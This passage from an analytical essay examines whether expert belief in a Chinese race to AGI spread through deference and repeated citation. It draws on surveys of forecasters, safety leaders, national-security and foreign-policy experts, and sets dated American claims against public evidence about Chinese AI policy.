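Sam Clarke (2022) raised a milder version of the Curveball problem in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, an October 2022 post on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI. People there often ask one another for their "AI timelines", their estimates of when AGI or something like it will arrive. Clarke suspected that few of those who gave a date had worked it out for themselves. If so, people were treating one another's dates as independent impressions when all of them might have come from "(e.g.) ten people".

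Clarke feared that people would then hold their dates too firmly and think the question largely settled because they kept hearing the same answers. He also worried that groups whose members mostly talked to one another might settle on similar dates for no good reason. He proposed that people say whom they are deferring to, and how. For example, someone might say that she simply adopted one researcher's date, or that she put her own numbers into a published model after half an hour's thought. He also proposed that anyone who asks for a date ask how the person arrived at it.

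The senator could adopt this rule for her ten advisers at no cost. If six of them say they rely on the same colleague, who reads Chinese planning documents, she should call that colleague.

One reader replied to Clarke with a story from 2018. More than a dozen people had told this reader that AI would soon pass a certain threshold, and when asked why, they said that clever people they trusted thought so. The reader talked to a couple of those people and traced the view to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The endorsements therefore amounted to roughly one independent prediction, which proved correct when AI passed the threshold about a year later.

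Clarke's rule works only if people know when they are deferring. Another reader pointed out that someone who hears technical reasons for an early date may think she is judging the reasons when she is trusting the speaker, who may have left out the counterarguments or never heard them. An adviser who has read three essays about Chinese chip subsidies could sincerely say she formed her own view, though she has never seen a Chinese budget and the essayists chose what to tell her.

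### Ninety-one people and five names

Clarke also ran a survey that month at the suggestion of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. Ninety-one users of the EA Forum and LessWrong each named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. According to Clarke's *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), the two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had written a long report that compared computers with brains to estimate when AGI would arrive. The next most common answers were Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each with about twice as many mentions as anyone ranked below these four.

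These five people's views were less varied than their number suggests. Clarke thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so he also counted them as a single cluster. Someone who deferred to all three would have been relying on much the same reasoning each time.

Such concentration could make the average forecast much less accurate. Suppose 61 of the 91 people had worked out their own dates, and the other 30 had all adopted one forecaster's. If the errors in the separately derived dates were independent and about equally large, the average of all 91 would be only about as accurate as the average of nine independent dates, because that forecaster's date would count for a third of it.

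The survey can't show whether anything like this happened, because Clarke didn't ask how much weight people gave to the names they listed. The hub in DeGroot's model had half of the total influence because every analyst gave it half their weight, and it would have had much less if each had given it a twentieth. The survey also can't show a cascade, because researchers would need to know the order in which people formed their views and whether they set aside evidence of their own. A person who has no evidence and adopts the date in a long, public and carefully argued report may be doing the most sensible thing available.

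The answer "myself" is also doubtful. One LessWrong user, who had probably answered that way, wrote after seeing the results that their "inside view" had partly been confusion, strong intuitions and beliefs picked up from people around them. Another user suspected that some people claimed to have their own view because it is "cool" to have one. But this second user was also surprised by how many different names respondents gave, which is some evidence against Clarke's fear that everything came from ten people.

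Anyone on the two forums could answer, so the 91 respondents may not be typical even of the forums' users. They answered a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many more people have since started working on AI policy, and these newcomers may listen to entirely different people.

### Memos before the questionnaire

A later survey, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), covered more senior people. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival, gave answers that the organizers could publish. The median respondent saw an even chance of AGI by 2033. Estimates of the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort on the danger that some people might use AI to seize power over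 everyone else.

US-China relations were also among the fields that respondents most wanted to expand. This doesn't show what they think of the strong race claim, because people who believe Beijing is racing and people who believe Washington has imagined the race would both want more work on the relationship.

In the discussion under the results, a reader called Jan complained of an "echo chambre". He wrote that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with a set of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the most prominent proponents of those ideas, polled them, and then reported that the leaders of the field agreed. Several widely read memos had argued for more attention to the same danger that 43 of the 59 then wanted more work on.

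The organizer accepted that some popular memos had made this case and that some attendees had answered after reading them, but thought the effect was smaller than Jan implied. The organizers had highlighted certain memos only at the start and soon switched to ranking memos by attendees' votes. Attendees voted heavily for memos about people misusing AI that obeys them, while some of the highlighted memos got fewer votes. Many attendees would have thought about these questions long before, and many had probably answered before they looked at the memos, though the organizer didn't have the full data.

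Whether people answered before or after reading the memos matters because answers given beforehand are closer to independent impressions, and the published total combines both groups. Suppose 30 people answered before reading and 29 answered afterwards. If 18 of the first group and 25 of the second wanted more effort on the danger, the total would be 43, and the memos would appear to have raised support from 60 to 86 per cent. But the total would also be 43 if 22 of the first group and 21 of the second wanted more effort, in which case the memos would appear to have made almost no difference.

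Knowing when each person answered would help but would not be conclusive. Attendees who read the memos first may already have been more interested in the subject. If the memos did change people's minds, it may have been because their arguments were good, which is presumably why the organizers circulated them. The votes are also weaker evidence of independent judgement than they look, since attendees who sorted memos by votes would have read the popular ones first.

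Selection could produce agreement at this summit even if the attendees had never influenced one another. The middle half of respondents gave years between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI. One reader estimated that the same range in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The earlier survey asked about automating all work, while the summit's definition of AGI required automating only 90% of jobs, and AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys. But another reader noted that people who expect AGI in the distant future seldom become leaders in AI safety. Others in the discussion named five groups that the organizers might have underrepresented, including campaigners for a pause and academic researchers. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented.

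### Officials and foreign-policy experts on AI

National security professionals are closer to the decisions about China. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and technical experts, 93 per cent of whom had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The researchers worked with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development. One of them, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, says in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a very few years.

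The expert forecasting panel described earlier put AGI at around 2050, if it comes this century. Different definitions of AGI explain some of the gap between the panel and the national security professionals, but probably not all of it. A senator who consulted only one of these groups might think experts agree that AGI is imminent, or that it is decades away, depending on which group she asked.

The institute's respondents don't all seem to favour racing. According to the press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 per cent put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership. So most of these respondents, who work on national security, were willing to express serious doubts about whether staying ahead is worth the risk, at least in a survey. Someone with those doubts can still believe that China is racing,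 and may even have the doubts because of that belief.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American membership organization and think tank, asked a broader group how AI would change world politics by 2035. Brandt and Segal (2026), in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses collected between April and June 2026. The respondents came mainly from CFR's membership and a network of similar institutes. Of those who gave personal details, 84 per cent were based in North America and 3 per cent in East Asia and the Pacific. Almost three quarters rated themselves as familiar with international relations, but only 39 per cent said the same about AI.

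These experts split into two camps. Forty-six per cent expected that only a few actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54 per cent expected dozens. Only one in ten gave an answer near the middle. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, suggest that one side expects progress to keep requiring enormous amounts of computing power, while the other expects cheaper methods. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 per cent expected only a few actors, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over. The two age groups may mix with different people, or the older respondents may have seen more technologies start out expensive and then spread.

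The split bears indirectly on the strong race claim. If dozens of countries and companies will be able to build the best AI by 2035, it is hard to see how building it first would give China lasting dominance. China's leaders might race anyway because they expect that ability to be concentrated, as nearly half of CFR's respondents do. But an adviser who expects AI to spread widely and also warns that the winner will dominate forever should explain to the senator how both could be true.

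More than 80 per cent of respondents to CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* thought that international governance of AI in 2035 would be closer to fragmented than to coherent. If a binding agreement did emerge by then, the largest group expected it to come from a deal between the United States and China, which Brandt and Segal call "a dim prospect" given relations between the two countries. More than half thought that a conflict between the two countries would concentrate the ability to build advanced AI in fewer hands. The questionnaire also includes a question on whether the two countries will form a duopoly or one will fall far behind. It has no question on whether China is racing to AGI, or on where respondents got their views.

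### How threatening is the Belt and Road?

There are more detailed surveys of China specialists, but they cover the country in general and not its AI. In late 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asked American experts how China sees the United States. In the resulting report, *Surveying the Experts*, about half answered "strategic competitor", almost as many chose the harsher "adversary", and only 5 per cent said a normal partner. The experts largely agreed that there was a rivalry but disagreed about how hostile it was. Similarly, most people in the AI debate agree on the weak race claim.

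Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, tested the common belief that Americans have reached a consensus about the threat from China. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,931 members of the public and 1,270 foreign-policy experts. The experts included 255 people who had held fairly senior posts under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump, 231 think tank researchers and 789 academics (these add up to 1,275, five more than the stated total). Respondents rated from 0 to 6 how much they thought the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and power stations abroad, threatened American interests.

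The former officials, whom Lin and Ralston call policymakers, felt 0.82 to 1.07 points more threatened than each of the other groups. The other groups were close to neutral on average. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in every group, and the gap was widest among policymakers, at 1.05 points. Among think tank researchers, security specialists were about half a point more worried than their colleagues. East Asia specialists were 0.3 to 0.4 points less worried than other experts.

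These gaps are hard to reconcile with a consensus across the whole foreign-policy profession, but easier to reconcile with several smaller ones, because a group's average doesn't show whether its members reached their views separately. The gaps also don't show who was right. Officials may have seen secret reports that academics hadn't, spent years among colleagues who assumed the worst, or gone into government because they were already worried. Lin and Ralston warn that regional specialists can get too close to a subject and miss its wider consequences, while security specialists tend to see everything as great-power competition.

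Lin and Ralston also tested whether people would respond to reassurance. Each respondent read a randomly assigned version of a text saying that China's foreign minister had called concerns about the programme in Africa overstated. One version gave no reason. In the others, the minister said that China was cancelling and restructuring African debts, that everyone could gain from the programme, or that China was only doing what America did.

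Think tank researchers who read about debt relief rated the threat half a point lower than those who read the version without a reason. Lin and Ralston call debt relief a costly signal because cancelling debts costs China money. The appeal to fairness instead raised ratings among policymakers and the public by about 0.23 points. None of the messages seemed to reassure policymakers as a group. The promise that everyone could gain lowered ratings by around half a point among Republicans, security specialists and East Asia specialists, who otherwise disagreed with one another.

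The response to debt relief suggests that think tank researchers were still open to persuasion, but the evidence is modest. If the 231 researchers were divided evenly, only about 58 read each version. If their ratings typically varied by 1.5 points, chance alone would often produce differences of 0.3 between two groups of that size. Testing three messages on four groups of people also produces twelve comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one of twelve independent comparisons would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

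If the effect is real, it is evidence against double counting, which makes people hard to persuade. It is much weaker evidence against a cascade, which modest news can break. Policymakers' lack of response is harder to interpret. They may have dismissed the proposal because it was Chinese, or reasoned that a minister can talk about debt relief at a press conference without committing himself to anything. To find out which, researchers could attribute the same words to a Japanese minister in some copies of the survey.

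### Three thousand reports, five countries

Officials mostly read what experts publish, not what they tell survey researchers in private. For *The Chinese are coming!*, Ketchley, Andersen and Sending (2025) collected 3,006 reports, briefings, blog posts and podcast transcripts about the Middle East and North Africa. The texts total nearly 14 million words and came from 13 American think tanks between 2018 and mid-2023. Eleven of the 13 were on a list of institutions that the State Department had called particularly useful.

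Ketchley and colleagues used word embeddings to find out what the writers meant by the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI). A computer program turned each term into a list of numbers based on the words that appeared within six words of it, so that terms used near similar words got similar lists. The words whose lists were most similar to that of "BRI" concerned building ("infrastructure", "projects"), money ("loans", "debt") and expansion ("inroads", "ambitious").

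The researchers then used a topic model, which finds themes in a collection of texts by identifying words that tend to occur together, and treats each text as a mixture of those themes. Of the 50 themes it found, the one containing China and the Belt and Road appeared most often alongside competition between great powers and the security of Iran and the Gulf's shipping lanes. American strategists had worried about both of these long before the Belt and Road existed.

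By 2023, more than 15 per cent of the texts mentioned the initiative. Over the whole period, 220 texts mentioned it, compared with 203 that mentioned the International Monetary Fund and 456 that mentioned the World Bank. Yet China had built very little. Every country in the region had joined the initiative, but only five (Sudan, Morocco, Mauritania, Egypt and Jordan) had a completed project financed by China's two main development banks. The region had received less Chinese development finance than any other in the world. Egypt had agreed loans of $20 billion in 2017 but received only a little over $4 billion. News in 2019 that China would put more than $400 billion into Iran alarmed analysts, but several years later none of that investment had appeared.

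Counting mentions is a rough way to measure alarm. One of the six texts that Ketchley and colleagues examine closely comes from the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained foreign policy. It mentions the Belt and Road, but warns that Americans will use the threat of China to justify keeping troops in the Gulf. Think tanks also write about what might happen next, so they can reasonably give a project more attention than its current size warrants. The researchers acknowledge that China was also becoming more important in the region in other ways. It traded heavily there and in 2023 helped Saudi Arabia and Iran restore relations.

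Still, the close reading supports the researchers' main complaint, because the texts they quote treat the Belt and Road as an established presence in the region and seldom check what China has built. Ketchley and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether "conviction, cynicism, or simply ignorance" explains this. Analysts may sincerely see a threat, may have learned that mentioning China attracts attention and money, or may be repeating one another in an echo chamber. By the end of the article the researchers lean towards incentives, but they have no evidence about what any analyst privately believed or was paid to write.

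How analysts used the figure of $400 billion promised to Iran could help separate these explanations. If they were copying one another, their reports should have repeated the figure with the same wording and the same few footnotes, even after news that the money hadn't come. If they were responding to incentives, institutions whose donors cared most about China should have mentioned the figure most, and mentions should fall once another threat attracts more funding. If they were simply convinced by the original news, they should have dropped the figure once they learned it was wrong.

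Lin and Ralston reply that even if an echo chamber exists, it "is not unbreakable", because the think tank researchers in their survey responded to debt relief. Both teams could be right, since a researcher may take account of a new fact when shown it but still not look for one when she needs a sentence about China in a report on Iran.

### What a direct test would need

Neither China study concerns AI. The same habits might well appear in reports about AI, because the AI race, like the Belt and Road, is vague enough for writers to connect it to almost any other worry. But claims about intentions in Beijing are harder to check than claims about railways in Egypt, which researchers can count. The table shows how far each study is from a direct test of whether contact between experts has inflated or deflated their belief in a race.

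| Study | Subject | China's AI | Followed over time | Sources of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | AI timelines | No | No | Names only |
| Summit survey | AGI dates, risks and priorities | Only China–US relations as a priority | No | No |
| CFR | AI and world order in 2035 | Yes, but not a race to AGI | No | No |
| Lin and Ralston | Belt and Road | No | No | No |
| Ketchley and colleagues | Belt and Road in think tank texts | No | Institutions, not individuals | No |

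A direct test would ask the same experts the same questions several times, perhaps every three months for two years. It would include specialists on China as well as on AI, sceptics as well as believers, and as many newcomers as possible, since people may shift most in their first months in the field. Each time, the experts would estimate the probabilities of the weak and the strong race claim separately, first from their independent impression and then taking account of other people's opinions. A large gap between the first and second estimates for a claim would show that they were deferring. They would also name whom they deferred to, as Clarke suggests.

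Repeated surveys of AI experts already exist. In the discussion of one panel, under *Introducing LEAP*, critics objected that the organizers had presented experts' guesses about what other panel members would say as if they were probabilities of the events themselves. The organizers corrected their report. It would be useful for a survey about China to ask both "How likely is this?" and "What will your colleagues say?", but it should keep the two questions separate.

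The experts would also list the two or three sources that had influenced them most since the previous round, and the researchers would trace each one to its origin. Four newsletters and a podcast about one speech by Xi Jinping would count as one source, and so would a budget document that only one expert had found. Tracing sources is laborious, and people often misremember what persuaded them, so it would help if the experts saved links as they read.

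Experts who all become more worried in the same month may have influenced one another or may have read the same alarming news, and following them over time can't by itself distinguish the two. Researchers would also need to randomize some of the contact. A conference could randomly assign guests to discussion groups, or ask a randomly chosen half for their probabilities before circulating the papers and the other half afterwards.

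They would also need to estimate how much of any shift the new evidence justified. Suppose a workshop raises its guests' average probability for the strong claim from 40 to 55 per cent. The researchers could give the same papers, and a written summary of the arguments, to similar experts who did not attend. If those experts also move from 40 to about 55, the material explains the shift. If they move only to 43, most of the workshop's shift came from something else, such as the influence of the other guests. The material might be one-sided, so another group could spend as many hours looking for evidence against the workshop's conclusion. The same procedure would work for a workshop of sceptics whose average fell from 40 to 25.

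Such a study would need more people than most of these gatherings have. If individual experts' probabilities typically move up or down by 20 points between rounds for various reasons, a study with 200 experts divided evenly between two conditions could reliably detect an average effect of about 8 points. With the 59 who answered at the summit, it could reliably detect only average effects of about 15 points or more. It would need still more people if those at the same table influenced one another, because each table would then count for little more than one person.

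The organizers of the next summit could still run a small version at almost no cost. They would send everyone the questionnaire before and after opening the memos, and ask both times whether China is racing.

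## The claim of a Chinese race to AGI, set against the dated evidence

No survey has tracked what AI strategy experts believe about China from year to year, but many of their claims are public and dated, so anyone can compare a claim with what outsiders knew about China at the time. If a claim became more common in years that brought little new evidence about China, something else probably caused the increase.

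### Six American statements

Transformer supplies much of the American side of this record, and it has a stake in the story. Its article draws on its author's forthcoming paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy, appears in the story and also funds the centre where the author is a resident journalist. However, most of the statements the article quotes are public. In the table, the words of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, come from *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the US-China commission's come from Rendall and colleagues, and OpenAI's come from ChinaTalk.

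| Date | Statement | Kind of claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly tells US intelligence officials that China has an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Strong | None reported |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI says China's "plans, resources and progress" should concern Americans | Weak | Chinese AI in general |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" warns of what could follow "if and when" Beijing mobilizes for AGI | Forecast | Reasoning about what China's leaders will do |
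| November 2024 | The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI | Advice | Nothing about China in the words quoted |
| January 2025 | David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, says a Chinese model shows that the race is "very competitive" | Weak | DeepSeek's R1 model |
| By April 2025 | OpenAI says China is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Weak | Probably China's 2017 AI plan |

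Only Altman's remark presents a Chinese drive for AGI as a fact. The New Yorker, which made the remark public, reported that he was asking for billions in government funding at the time. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Others have made the strong claim more openly. In The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh objects to American technologists and policymakers who have said since ChatGPT that the two countries are locked in a race to AGI. People can also assume the claim without stating it. The commission's advice to start "racing to and acquiring" AGI implies a rival but doesn't say what the rival is doing. An implied claim is hard to check because nobody has to give a source for it.

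### What outsiders knew about China

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese leaders then thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). Chinese start-ups' share of global investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. But the state's much-publicized AI "megaproject" was worth only about $300 million, ChinaTalk notes, and paid for dozens of small research projects. When Altman spoke to the officials, there was public evidence that the Chinese government was keen on AI, but none that it had an AGI project.

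By 2021 the national commission had good grounds for the weak claim. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and China published more AI research than any other country. But the Chinese government was also cracking down on its technology companies. It had stopped the financial company Ant from selling shares and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. That would be strange for a government racing to AGI, though Singer and Sheehan think China's leaders felt free to do it because they believed the country had largely caught up.

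The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that China had not caught up. Yet Transformer reports that key members of the Biden administration became more worried about AGI after the release, and that American policy settled on stopping China from reaching AGI first. The Cairo Review dates the start of the focus on China earlier, to 2021 and 2022. On either account, fear of a Chinese lead grew around the time that Chinese AI was mainly in the news for having fallen behind.

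Officials could still have been reasoning well. ChatGPT was evidence that AGI might arrive sooner than expected, and a race to AGI matters more if AGI is close. But it was not evidence about China. To reach the strong claim, officials had to assume that any rival government would see what they saw and act on it. Aschenbrenner made the same assumption in 2024 when he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI.

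The best new evidence for the strong claim was the Politburo's ambiguous reference to AGI in spring 2023, but it looked weaker within months. An article in the party newspaper, People's Daily, explained the term as AI that can do many tasks and said it was at an early stage. ChinaTalk describes a funding round in which a ministry listed AGI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects aimed to build data centres with 1,024 chips each by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Anyone who heard about the Politburo's statement but not these details would have thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

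There was little sign of change in 2024. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May to discuss AI. The Americans brought technical experts to talk about safety, while the Chinese sent mostly foreign-affairs officials with other priorities, and the talks stalled. In November, the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. That same month, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons.

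China's detailed "AI+" plan, issued in summer 2025, is about spreading AI through industry and public services. According to Transformer, it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, has a passage that encourages people to "explore" paths towards AGI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a discussion of the plan among specialists, Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. The government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, doesn't mention AGI.

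*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xi and Trump agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The agreement is weak evidence for or against the strong claim, since the United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated over missiles while they were building them. Gao Wen's refusal to slow down and the *Qiushi* warning about an intelligence explosion came later in the year, and neither goes as far as the strong claim.

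### Following the citations back

Probably the most repeated fact in the debate is that China intends to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer, ChinaTalk, and Singer and Sheehan all attribute it to the 2017 plan. OpenAI's statement that China is determined to overtake America by 2030 almost certainly comes from the same plan. A reader who saw the claim in all four places would have only one source for it, though a good one. The 2030 goal was set in 2017 for the AI industry that existed then, but in a discussion of AGI it sounds like a deadline for AGI.

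The claim that China has a Manhattan Project for AGI goes back to a reported remark by Sam Altman. Seven years later, the US-China commission used nearly the same phrase for a programme it wanted America to start. Nothing suggests that the commission got the phrase from Altman, and others had already used the comparison. But someone who half remembered both could easily mistakenly think that two sources had reported a Chinese project.

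The claim that China isn't racing comes from more people than that, but fewer than it seems, because some of them are involved in more than one source. Besides the overlaps already described, Matt Sheehan co-wrote the Carnegie paper and is one of Transformer's main experts. Paul Triolo wrote the Cairo Review essay and contributed to the DigiChina forum. Graham Webster, whom Transformer quotes, co-edited the forum.

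These sceptics mostly rely on published Chinese plans, speeches and budgets, which are much better evidence than a private remark to officials because other specialists can read them and correct the sceptics' mistakes. But when five specialists all notice that the AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI, their agreement still rests on one document.

### The case against an all-out race

Sheehan told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party judges a technology by how it can serve the party's economic, political and social goals over the next five years. On this view, Beijing wants AI for the same reasons it wants electricity, and the AI+ plan continues a policy that began before ChatGPT. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly argues in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI.

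Evidence on spending and chips supports those who doubt that China is racing to AGI. Kyle Chan, writing for Brookings, puts four American companies' planned AI spending at $650 billion for 2026. Alibaba's plan, which ChinaTalk calls the largest AI infrastructure investment ever by a private Chinese company, is about $17.5 billion a year. Those who believe China is racing reply that American export controls prevent it from building huge clusters. But by one estimate, China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. It instead spread them across small data centres, many of which were partly idle.

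The most telling evidence in Chan's article is that Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its own chipmakers after Washington relaxed restrictions on selling them to China. A government that wanted above all to reach AGI first would probably have bought as many as it could. Beijing may have been thinking of a longer contest in which it can't depend on American chips, but that would still mean it isn't in an all-out sprint now.

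Xi also seems to worry about overinvestment in AI. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, reports that in July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. An economist who advises the industry ministry warned that local governments' support for new industries could cause serious overcapacity.

### The case that sceptics are missing something

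Several founders of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek calls it "our destination", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot calls it the only thing worth doing in the next ten years. They may be talking to investors, as their American counterparts do. The interest extends beyond private companies. Zhu Songchun, one of the scientists whose doubts about large language models Fu describes, also directs a state-backed AGI programme.

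Some of these ideas have reached China's top leaders. Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI requires machines that can act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session Xi chaired. She also finds that the Five-Year Plan's priorities closely match what Chinese AI scientists had already been saying about how to reach AGI. Lu Chuanying argues in the report by Xiao and colleagues that AGI is too uncertain and expensive for the state to limit itself to support and regulation.

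There is also some secrecy, though Rendall and colleagues say they do not yet see the level that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they may be right. By July 2025, Singer and Sheehan had described reports that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Provincial officials were reportedly screening the company's potential investors and telling headhunters to leave its staff alone. A government might do this to protect any valuable company, but is more likely to if it thinks the work is strategically vital.

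Qian's most important argument is that sceptics read too much into Chinese organizations' silence about AGI. In September 2025 a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai described a system that trains on its own experience and had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. American laboratories would call these steps towards self-improving AI, but neither Chinese organization used that term. China could therefore make progress towards AGI without anyone there announcing that goal.

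She makes the opposite point just as firmly, that a mention of AGI in an official document doesn't show how determined Beijing is. Believers in the race who use her argument therefore can't treat the Five-Year Plan's mention of AGI as an admission and the AI+ plan's omission of it as concealment. Analysts made a similar mistake during the missile gap when they gave almost no weight to a missing launch site.

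Qian doesn't make the strong claim either. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and writes of a future decision to race, which implies that Beijing hasn't made one yet. Many of the Chinese scientists she describes also have a different goal from the American laboratories. They expect intelligence to come from robots that learn by acting in the world, which they think will take much longer than automating software research.

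### What one word in the Five-Year Plan changed

Specialists still disagree about how to translate the plan's reference to AGI. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan translates it as "general-purpose AI" and says the term refers to the range of uses, not human-like intelligence. Qian thinks that translation was safe in 2017 but no longer is, because the plan separately covers "general-purpose large models". If the drafters had meant only versatile AI, they would hardly have needed both terms. She concludes that the view of AI as mainly an economic tool for Beijing is becoming harder to defend.

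The plan's one modest line about exploring AGI doesn't make the strong claim much more likely, because a government in an all-out race might well give AGI much more prominence, or leave it out to avoid attention. Suppose someone thought before March 2026 that Beijing probably had little interest in AGI, might be curious about it, and was unlikely to be in an all-out race. The table gives invented probabilities for each of these possibilities, and for the plan containing such a line in each case.

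| Beijing's attitude to AGI | Before the plan | Chance of this wording | After the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest | 60% | 10% | 22% |
| Curious | 30% | 60% | 67% |
| All-out race | 10% | 30% | 11% |

The wording makes it much less likely that Beijing has little interest in AGI, but it hardly affects the probability of an all-out race. Someone who knew of only these two positions would have to reject the first, and might wrongly conclude that the evidence showed a race.

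In April 2025, ChinaTalk said it would change its mind if the government or major investors radically centralized resources and changed their public tone. The tone has changed somewhat. Chorzempa notes that the plan refers to "fierce international competition" and uses military metaphors. The plan also mentions possible "ultra-large" computing clusters and continues work on a national network to pool computing power. But Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the forum, sees the network as a way to get more out of scarce chips and stop local governments from building unneeded data centres. By ChinaTalk's test, this evidence should have made sceptics a little less sure, but not changed their minds.

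### Did the sceptical view spread by repetition too?

To some extent, it probably did. Rendall and colleagues cite news from September 2026 but still rely partly on ChinaTalk's debate of April 2025, although ChinaTalk warned that its arguments could date quickly and has since published Qian's article. They do mention an NBC report that China is starting to talk about superintelligence, and they say only that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing. Fu describes scepticism about large language models as the prevailing view among Chinese experts, citing a survey from March 2023. He admits in a note that the survey came out before China's first chatbot and that some experts may have changed their minds.

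Some of the evidence for the argument about translation may also be out of date. The argument was a good answer to people who read too much into the Politburo's words in 2023. Transformer used it again in 2026 without discussing the separate mention of general-purpose models that Qian thinks undermines it. Costigan reached a similar conclusion about the plan itself, so this could also be an honest disagreement about Chinese usage.

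But Qian belongs to the same small community as the sceptics she disagrees with. She thanks Scott Singer, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, for mentoring her project, and she introduces the Chinese idea of AGI with a quotation that Chan translated. Despite these ties, she was able to publish an argument against part of the sceptics' view, in an outlet that had sided with them, which suggests that the group does respond to new evidence.

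### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office in January 2025. The release is a useful test of whether evidence was driving opinion, because everyone heard the same news at about the same time. If evidence was driving opinion, people should have become more confident only about what R1 showed.

R1 showed that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models, and people who had not expected this were right to change their minds quickly. It was excellent evidence for the weak claim but much poorer evidence about the Chinese state. A hedge fund owned DeepSeek and funded all its work. Singer and Sheehan write that China's leaders were "seemingly surprised" by its success, which would be odd if they had been running an all-out effort to build AGI.

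Suppose a model as good as R1 was one and a half times as likely to appear if the strong claim was true as if it was false. Suppose also that its success was three times as likely to surprise China's leaders if the claim was false as if it was true. Together, the model's appearance and the leaders' surprise would halve the odds that the claim was true. Someone who had given it a 20 per cent chance should then have given it about 11 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but they show how someone who heard only that the model had appeared could become more convinced of the strong claim, even though the full news counted against it.

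Americans drew opposite lessons from R1. Sacks said it proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order on AI, which Sacks thought had held American companies back. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay on DeepSeek that democracies must have better models than China's, and he favours tighter export controls. The same news can't have implied both policies by itself, so each man's conclusion must have depended partly on what he already believed about regulation and chips.

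Some people forecast that R1 would lead Beijing to start racing to AGI, which was reasonable in early 2025. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi within weeks. The Bank of China had just announced a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years. Even Zhu Xiaohu, a Chinese investor who had called believers in AGI delusional, said DeepSeek was almost making him a believer. But venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, and the AI+ plan that summer was about applications. Anyone who had made the forecast should then have become less confident in it.

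Nobody recorded their probabilities, so we don't know whether they did. According to Transformer, many influential people in Washington and Silicon Valley still treated the race as a simple fact in 2026. If so, this doesn't look like a rational cascade, because the AI+ plan should have been enough to break one. It would fit people who had counted the same evidence many times and so were barely swayed by one contrary document. It would also fit people who had never heard of the AI+ plan, or who had reasons to keep talking about a race whatever Beijing did.

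### Who gains from talk of a race

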